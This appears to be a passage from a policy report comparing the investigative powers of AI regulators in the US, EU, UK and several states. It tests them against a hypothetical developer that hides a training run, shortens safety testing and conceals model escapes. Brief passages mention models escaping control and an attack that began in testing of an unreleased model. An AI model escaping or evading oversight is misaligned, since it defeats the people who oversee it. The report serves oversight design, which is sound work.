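First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed the case as premature. The subpoena was not "self-executing", meaning New Jersey needed a state court order to enforce it. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether a company could sue before such an order, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company could, at least in a case like this one. Donors might stay away as soon as they heard of the demand, so First Choice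 had suffered an injury even if the state never enforced it.

The Court decided only that First Choice could sue, not whether the subpoena was legal. A day later, according to O'Neil's *DEFYING SCOTUS?* (2026), New Jersey asked a state court to lift its temporary hold on the subpoena and settle that question. First Choice returned to the federal trial court in June to ask it to block the subpoena, as Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reported. The court does not seem to have ruled on that request yet.

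The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union, among others, supported First Choice. Twenty states and the District of Columbia opposed it, warning that recipients of demands would rush to federal court instead of negotiating. Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* argues that the ruling is narrower than this warning implies, because it rests on a civil rights law that covers state officials and on a particular injury to free association.

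The Supreme Court's First Choice ruling may not help a company that wants to sue a federal agency such as the FTC. The Trump administration supported First Choice but insisted that federal subpoenas follow different rules (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court lets faith-based pregnancy centers fight subpoena on First Amendment grounds*). Media Matters argued that the ruling supported its own case against the FTC, but that case ended before the appeals court could decide whether it did.

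The ruling would probably do little to help Quillmere, even against a state regulator, because a demand for chip invoices doesn't make anyone afraid to express an opinion. Quillmere would have a stronger claim if the state also demanded its messages with a trade association about opposing an AI bill, so a regulator that wants the invoices quickly should leave those messages out of its demand.

### Safeguards against misuse

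The least burdensome safeguard is a written statement of purpose. Before sending a demand, an official should have to record what conduct the agency suspects or wants to understand, which law applies, and why this recipient is likely to have the evidence. The US law on civil investigative demands (CIDs) already requires part of this, and the appeals court judges noticed when the FTC left it out. If an investigation must stay secret, the agency can keep the full record sealed for a judge.

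A written record of a demand's purpose helps an honest regulator a great deal, although a dishonest official can record a false one. Suppose Quillmere's chief executive criticises the regulator in a speech, receives a demand a week later and claims retaliation. The regulator could probably defeat the claim with a memo, dated before the speech, about 24,000 unreported chips.

Requiring several commissioners' approval is meant to stop one person from using the agency against an enemy. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to the same party. But President Trump fired the Democratic commissioners, and in April 2026 Democratic senators questioned the remaining Republicans about their independence (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). The commissioners also do not vote on each demand. Under the AI resolution that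 three Democrats passed in 2023, a single Republican commissioner can now sign demands to AI companies.

Requiring commissioners to vote on each demand would protect recipients better, but it would slow routine work and could produce deadlocks. An AI regulator could require votes only on demands to journalists, nonprofits and independent evaluators, with at least one vote in favor from a commissioner chosen by the other party. That last condition would protect recipients only if the president could not fire the commissioner at will.

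Time limits would help recipients most. The FTC's demand to NewsGuard stood for almost eleven months before the agency dropped it. A law could cancel any demand that the agency has not taken to court within, say, 120 days of the deadline. The count should pause whenever the company asks for more time, since Quillmere would otherwise stall until the demand expired.

Early court review matters more when agencies can impose large daily fines, because a company may give in to an unlawful demand rather than risk losing in court after the fines have built up. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court recognised that the government might let "ruinous penalties accumulate" while avoiding a test in court, but it left the problem for another case. One solution is to give the company 20 days to challenge the demand in court and to suspend the fines until the judge rules, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days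 for the ruling. Meanwhile, the company would have to preserve all the evidence and hand over anything it did not dispute.

Court review is less effective if officials can choose the court. The US Justice Department demanded that many hospitals hand over the medical records of minors who had received gender-affirming care. After federal courts quashed such demands in at least eight decisions, the department switched to a grand jury in Texas. In July 2026 a judge in California blocked the new demand to Stanford's children's hospital and called the switch an obvious effort to find a friendlier court, according to The Stanford Daily's *Judge blocks DOJ’s request for medical records of Stanford’s transgender minors* (2026). An AI law could require the agency to enforce its demands in a court where the recipient is based.

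Some disputes end before they reach a judge. West Virginia's attorney general withdrew a subpoena in November 2026 after an advocacy group's education fund objected that the investigation threatened free speech, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund* (2026) reported. Many recipients comply without complaining publicly, and the petitions the FTC publishes come only from companies that were willing to contest a demand.

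Public statistics could fill that gap. US courts already publish yearly figures on the wiretaps judges approve and the arrests that follow. An AI regulator could report how many demands it sent to developers, suppliers, evaluators and news organisations, how long each group took to answer, and how many demands led to a case. Because there are only a few large developers, even these totals could reveal who is under investigation, so the regulator might have to publish them a year late. The figures would at least let legislators question a regulator that had, for example, sent thirty demands to evaluators and brought no cases.

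## The powers AI regulators have and the powers proposed for them

The FTC, the SEC and the competition authorities had their powers long before large AI models existed. Laws written for AI developers mostly give officials less investigative power. They require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but few let officials question an engineer or demand records from a chip seller. In the table, "not found" means the legal text contains no such power.

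| Regime | Purchase reports | Contracts | Testimony | Entry | Third parties | Direct fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models | Not found, though developers must document training compute | Yes, if needed to check compliance | Not found | Not found | Not found | Yes |
| EU Market Surveillance Regulation, for AI systems | Not found | Yes, if relevant to the system's compliance | Not found | Yes | Only businesses with duties under the AI Act | Yes, through a court in some countries |
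| AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Not found | Under the attorney general's general powers | Under the same general powers | Not found | Under the same general powers | No, a court decides |
| UK, with no AI law | Not found | Yes, in competition cases | Yes, in competition cases | Yes, in competition cases | Yes, in competition cases | Yes, in competition cases |
| US FTC | Only by Section 6(b) order | Yes | Yes | Access to documents only | Yes | No |
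| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Not found | Only what private assessors collect | Not found | Not found | Not found | No |

### What the EU can ask about a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models, meaning the trained networks, separately from the AI systems built on them, such as chatbots. The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

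A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in Quillmere's case. It must also keep technical documentation that covers the number of operations, the training time and the energy used. The Commission can therefore learn how much compute went into a model without seeing an invoice, but nobody has to report buying chips.

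Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying, which could include a contract. The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and the possible fines.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are not enough or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, over the internet or by other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

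Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that breaks the rules, ignores a request, refuses access or gives a misleading answer. The 3% limit for a misleading answer is three times the limit in EU competition law. Article 101 sets no daily penalty, so a developer does not owe more for each day it stays silent.

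None of these articles lets officials compel an interview, enter a building or demand information from a cloud supplier. The demands can go only to the model's developer or its representative, and a cloud company can decline a Commission request for help. Legislators probably left these powers out on purpose, because they had included similar ones two years earlier in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law lets the Commission inspect premises, interview people who consent, and demand information from other businesses likely to know about a suspected violation.

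The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. These procedures can cover matters such as deadlines and hearing rights, but they cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under Article 101 by early December 2026. It does not have to publish its requests for information, so it may have sent some without announcing them.

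### Wider powers over AI systems

National authorities can do much more when they investigate an AI system. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, written mainly for physical products such as toys and machinery, also applies to AI systems. It lets authorities demand documents and supply-chain details, carry out unannounced inspections, enter business premises to collect evidence, and take a product apart to see how it works. Some countries require a court's approval first. The regulation does not mention compelled interviews.

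Authorities can use these powers against businesses with duties under the AI Act, such as developers, importers and companies that use AI systems at work. A cloud company that only rents out chips has no such duties.

The AI Office sometimes has these powers too, because Article 75 of the AI Act gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority when the same company develops both a model and the system that runs on it. Most leading developers sell chatbots based on their own models, so the AI Office might be able to enter their offices. But it could enter only to check the chatbot's compliance, and the strictest rules for systems apply only to certain uses, such as hiring. An inspector checking whether a chatbot is properly labelled would struggle to justify searching for an unreported training run.

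In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the AI Office sole authority over most systems that developers build on their own models. The proposal left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the wider package in May 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not let the office demand a contract or question anyone, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

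The attorney general also has older and broader powers. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, investigate violations of law, inspect records, send written questions and subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone refuses, a state court can order them to comply. These powers extend beyond the developer, so California could subpoena Quillmere's chip sellers in a case about a false report. To compel a witness who lives in another state, it would need that state's help.

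New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an AI office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can already subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business. The Martin Act, a securities law, gives the attorney general similar powers over fraud against investors, which could cover the side letter if Quillmere had hidden it from other shareholders.

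Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Under Illinois's consumer fraud law, the attorney general can also demand sworn written statements, examine people under oath and subpoena records. These powers would help if Quillmere had told customers that it tested every model for twelve weeks.

So the states can investigate more than their AI laws suggest. But attorney general's offices also handle many other matters, from opioid lawsuits to charity fraud, and few have staff who can read a training log.

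### The United Kingdom

The UK has not passed a law aimed at developers of advanced models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of these models, but only with the developers' agreement, and cannot demand documents or fine anyone.

Other UK authorities have strong powers for their own purposes. The CMA can investigate whether the dinner involved an agreement between competitors. The data protection regulator can inspect how a company uses personal data and, under a 2025 law, compel interviews.

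The National Security and Investment Act 2021 may be the most useful for investigating deals. Investors must get approval before they take more than 25% of certain AI companies, and ministers can examine smaller stakes that give an investor influence over a company. Ministers can require anyone to provide information or give evidence for these reviews. A UK minister could therefore ask Quillmere's investor directly about the side letter, but only to decide whether the investment threatened national security.

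### The July text of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed public text in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer's duties would depend on its size, measured over 36 months and including its affiliates.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
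|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any, with a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire an independent verification organisation |

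An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the Under Secretary would license to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and it must describe any limits on its access. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

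Officials would get most of their evidence from these assessors. On request, the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full report and its supporting materials. If an IVO had copied Quillmere's side letter into its files, the officials could read it. But they could not demand a document that the IVO had never collected, and the bill gives them no power to issue subpoenas, compel testimony or enter a building.

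Even the right to see the full report would be only weakly enforceable. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating most of a developer's duties to its IVO, but not the duty to show officials the unredacted materials. If a developer refused, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but the developer would owe nothing for the delay.

Section 3 contains no investigative power either. It lets the Under Secretary write rules on safety frameworks, assessors' licences and the format of reports. The Under Secretary might still be able to collect compute data, because very large developers must send a follow-up report after each assessment with any additional information that regulations require. A regulation could ask for every chip the company owns or rents. Developers would probably object that such a regulation exceeds the rulemaking power, and the Office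 of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* would help them because it describes that power as "narrow".

Section 4 requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in them to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor gets access to staff and records, but the developer can forbid copying and note-taking. The developer then sends the Attorney General a redacted report. Another clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The Attorney General, who can sue, would therefore see less of these audits than the Under Secretary, who cannot.

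The same section requires large developers to name their owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. A listed company must name only holders of 50% or more, so the duty would reveal very little about developers once they go public. The duty also doesn't cover companies the developer owns, so Quillmere could leave out all three affiliates that bought its chips.

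The definition of "affiliate" also has a gap. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but omits direct control, which similar laws usually include. Read literally, it would cover a subsidiary that Quillmere owned through a holding company but might miss one that Quillmere owned directly. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could fix in a few words.

Section 8 is much more forceful and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could bring ten years in prison. An order would also bind affiliates and anyone else, such as a cloud company, who knew about it and helped the developer break it.

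The Secretary could therefore order a cloud company to stop running Quillmere's model but could not make the company disclose whether it was running the model. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. Without a power to collect evidence, the Secretary would depend on what assessors, insiders and the developer had provided.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the clause targets laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, so attorneys general would keep their subpoena power but have many fewer AI duties to investigate.

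Trahan has since changed this part. In November 2026 her office published a summary of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in force, but the full text was not yet out on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three major proposals and does not mention any new power to demand evidence.

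### The other bills in Congress

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and that the government would rely on IVOs to assess it. Schiff had already called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

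A regulator that approves releases has less need for a subpoena, because it can refuse approval until it gets the documents it wants. The FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, gets most of its evidence from drug companies this way. But a developer that keeps a model for its own staff may never apply for approval. Quillmere, for example, could use the model from its second training run to write code for years without applying.

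The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside developers instead of relying on private ones. It would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models, require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model. Compute is the easiest of these inputs to measure, so a limit might cap the number of chips a company uses for training.

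Enforcing such a cap requires counting the chips. If the cap were 30,000, Quillmere would report exactly that many while its affiliates and the foreign reseller supplied 40,000 more. Evaluators at Quillmere's headquarters might notice that a model seemed too capable for its reported compute, but they would need sellers' records to prove where the extra chips came from. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' announcement mentions a power to verify compute purchases. If the final text does not include one, the limit will constrain only companies that report their purchases honestly.

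Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up pre-release tests for advanced models and a voluntary incident-reporting system, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Voluntary reports are useful for learning from honest mistakes, but Quillmere and its rival would not send any.

Warner's other bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, is an environmental measure, but it could also help regulators track compute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would make data centres disclose their energy use, water use and emissions, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency. With energy figures for the three sites where Quillmere's affiliates keep their chips, a regulator could roughly estimate the maximum number of chips there. Data-centre operators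 often make local officials and electricity companies sign confidentiality agreements, so a disclosure law works better if it voids any term that blocks a required disclosure. It could leave the other terms in force, such as those that keep prices confidential.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Rep. Ted Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. One criterion is whether training the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the rental prices used earlier, that is close to the cost of a 10^26-operation run, so officials would again need to know how much compute a developer had used. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on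 Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed the strongest personal duty for executives. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, AI companies would need a public charter, and their executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Like the certificate from Bristol-Myers Squibb, these certifications would mainly help once somebody found other evidence. The framework would also ban exclusive bundling deals and stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

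### Where an inquiry into Quillmere would stall

#### The second training run

The EU's AI Office could ask Quillmere how much compute it used to train each of its models, and a false answer could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. But the AI Office could not use the AI Act to check the answer with the chip sellers or the reseller. Quillmere might also argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. According to the Commission's guidelines, the duty to notify can begin before training is finished, but no court has ruled on this.

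The FTC could question the sellers and landlords in the United States and put Quillmere's engineers under oath. But its investigation would probably stall before then, because Quillmere can hardly have misled customers about a model they have never heard of.

The FRONTIER Act would not require Quillmere to report a training run. Quillmere would have to include the model in its regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so leaving it out would be a violation, but the Under Secretary could discover the omission only through the yearly auditor or an insider. Quillmere would not need an IVO either, because it would fall well short of the $10 billion in spending that makes a developer "very large". Its 54,000 purchased chips, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, would have cost about $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion.

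#### The side letter

All three inquiries would do better here. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for every document that sets or changes how long testing lasts. Quillmere would have to produce the letter or lie. The best way to catch such a lie is to demand the same documents from the investor, but the AI Office could not do that.

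The FTC could demand the letter from both companies if Quillmere had advertised twelve weeks of testing. Its case would be much weaker if Quillmere had promised the testing only to a regulator.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who compared Quillmere's framework with its test records would probably notice that testing had stopped after three weeks. If the framework promised twelve weeks, that alone could bring a penalty. The auditor would then ask why testing had stopped, and Quillmere's staff, who would not be under oath, could say that the tests had finished early. The auditor could not question the investor.

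#### The dinner

The AI Act's duty to report a "serious incident" generally depends on harm, such as death, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape that damaged nothing outside the company would probably not qualify, so the two companies might not have broken the Act by hiding it. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to report some security breaches, but even then the AI Office could not make either chief executive describe the dinner.

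The FTC has the best chance because it can compel both of them to testify. It would need to treat the understanding as an unfair method of competition, and it could cite a 1986 Supreme Court case as precedent. A group of Indiana dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order against the dentists because they had jointly withheld information their customers wanted. Quillmere would reply that it had withheld the reports from a regulator, not from customers. The FTC could answer that business customers also choose models partly for their safety, but proving this in court might take years.

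The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than SB 53 or the EU does. Any "loss of control" of a frontier model counts, whether or not anyone is hurt, so Quillmere and its rival would probably have to report the escapes within 72 hours. Members of the public could also report them confidentially. But if Quillmere's head of safety testing reported them, the Under Secretary could only read the report, ask Quillmere about it and wait for an answer. The Justice Department could question the chief executives as part of a lawsuit, but only if it already had enough evidence to file one.

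### The case for a new power

Existing agencies investigate AI developers for reasons other than AI safety. The FTC protects customers and competition, the SEC protects investors, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Some of the most serious risks could come from a model that a company uses only internally, which may involve no misled customer and no export. An agency that enforces a safety duty should be able to demand evidence of whether a developer is meeting it without first finding a customer who was deceived.

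Emergency powers strengthen the argument for investigative powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to defend an order at a hearing and decide the matter within 30 days of the developer's application. Without good evidence, a Secretary might hesitate to stop a dangerous model, or might stop a safe one because of a rumour. A power to get logs from a cloud company within a day would make both mistakes less likely.

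Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says it is increasingly difficult to understand why models behave as they do (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If testing a model reveals less, investigators will depend more on documents and people to learn what its developer knew and decided.

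### The case for existing agencies and private verifiers

A new agency would need to hire investigators, write rules and win its first court cases. The FTC has already done these things, and Congress could have it enforce an AI law by including a single clause. The US law on children's online privacy, for example, treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC can use its civil investigative demands and seek penalties without having to find a separate deception. The same clause in an AI law would remove the main obstacle to the FTC asking Quillmere about its second training run.

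This looks like the best argument against a separate investigative agency, though it only addresses who should hold the power. The FTC would still need technical staff, and its demand to Media Matters shows why some people would not trust it with more power over AI evaluators.

Congressional committees can also demand contracts and testimony from almost anyone if the subject could lead to legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised many subpoenas to technology companies. But committees cannot fine Quillmere for shortening its tests, and they tend to investigate what is in the news.

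Supporters of private verifiers argue that no government can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. Private bodies can pay more than the civil service and try different methods, and they can lose their licences if they do bad work. A president would also find it harder to use them against a critic.

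Competition could equally push standards down. Developers would choose their own IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, and a strict IVO might lose its client to a less demanding one. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest, and an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

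Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the July bill because the market for verifiers would take years to build, while the limits on state laws would apply immediately. Trahan's revision answers the objection about state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan for private assessors, points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessors could be faster and more independent. This is a strong point, because a market with five customers is unlikely to be very competitive. But government assessors would have these advantages only if the government hired enough people, and the institute warns that approval requirements will be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test each new model.

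The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. AP reports that the accord AI executives signed in September relies largely on internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that a White House task force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. These auditors may start work long before any bill becomes law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed.

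In July the administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite. FINRA is a private body that supervises US brokers, and its rules require member firms and their staff to hand over records and testify. Those who refuse can lose the right to work in the industry. If developers had to join, an AI version could question Quillmere's chief executive without a subpoena. Like FINRA, it could not compel outsiders, so the investor, the landlord and the reseller could decline to answer.

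Verifiers would still be useful alongside a regulator with compulsory powers, because they are better placed to judge the quality of twelve weeks of tests. But they can do little about a company that lies to them, because they see its records by agreement or under a duty that only the developer owes. Private auditors and public examiners divide the work this way in banking, and a law on AI could do the same.
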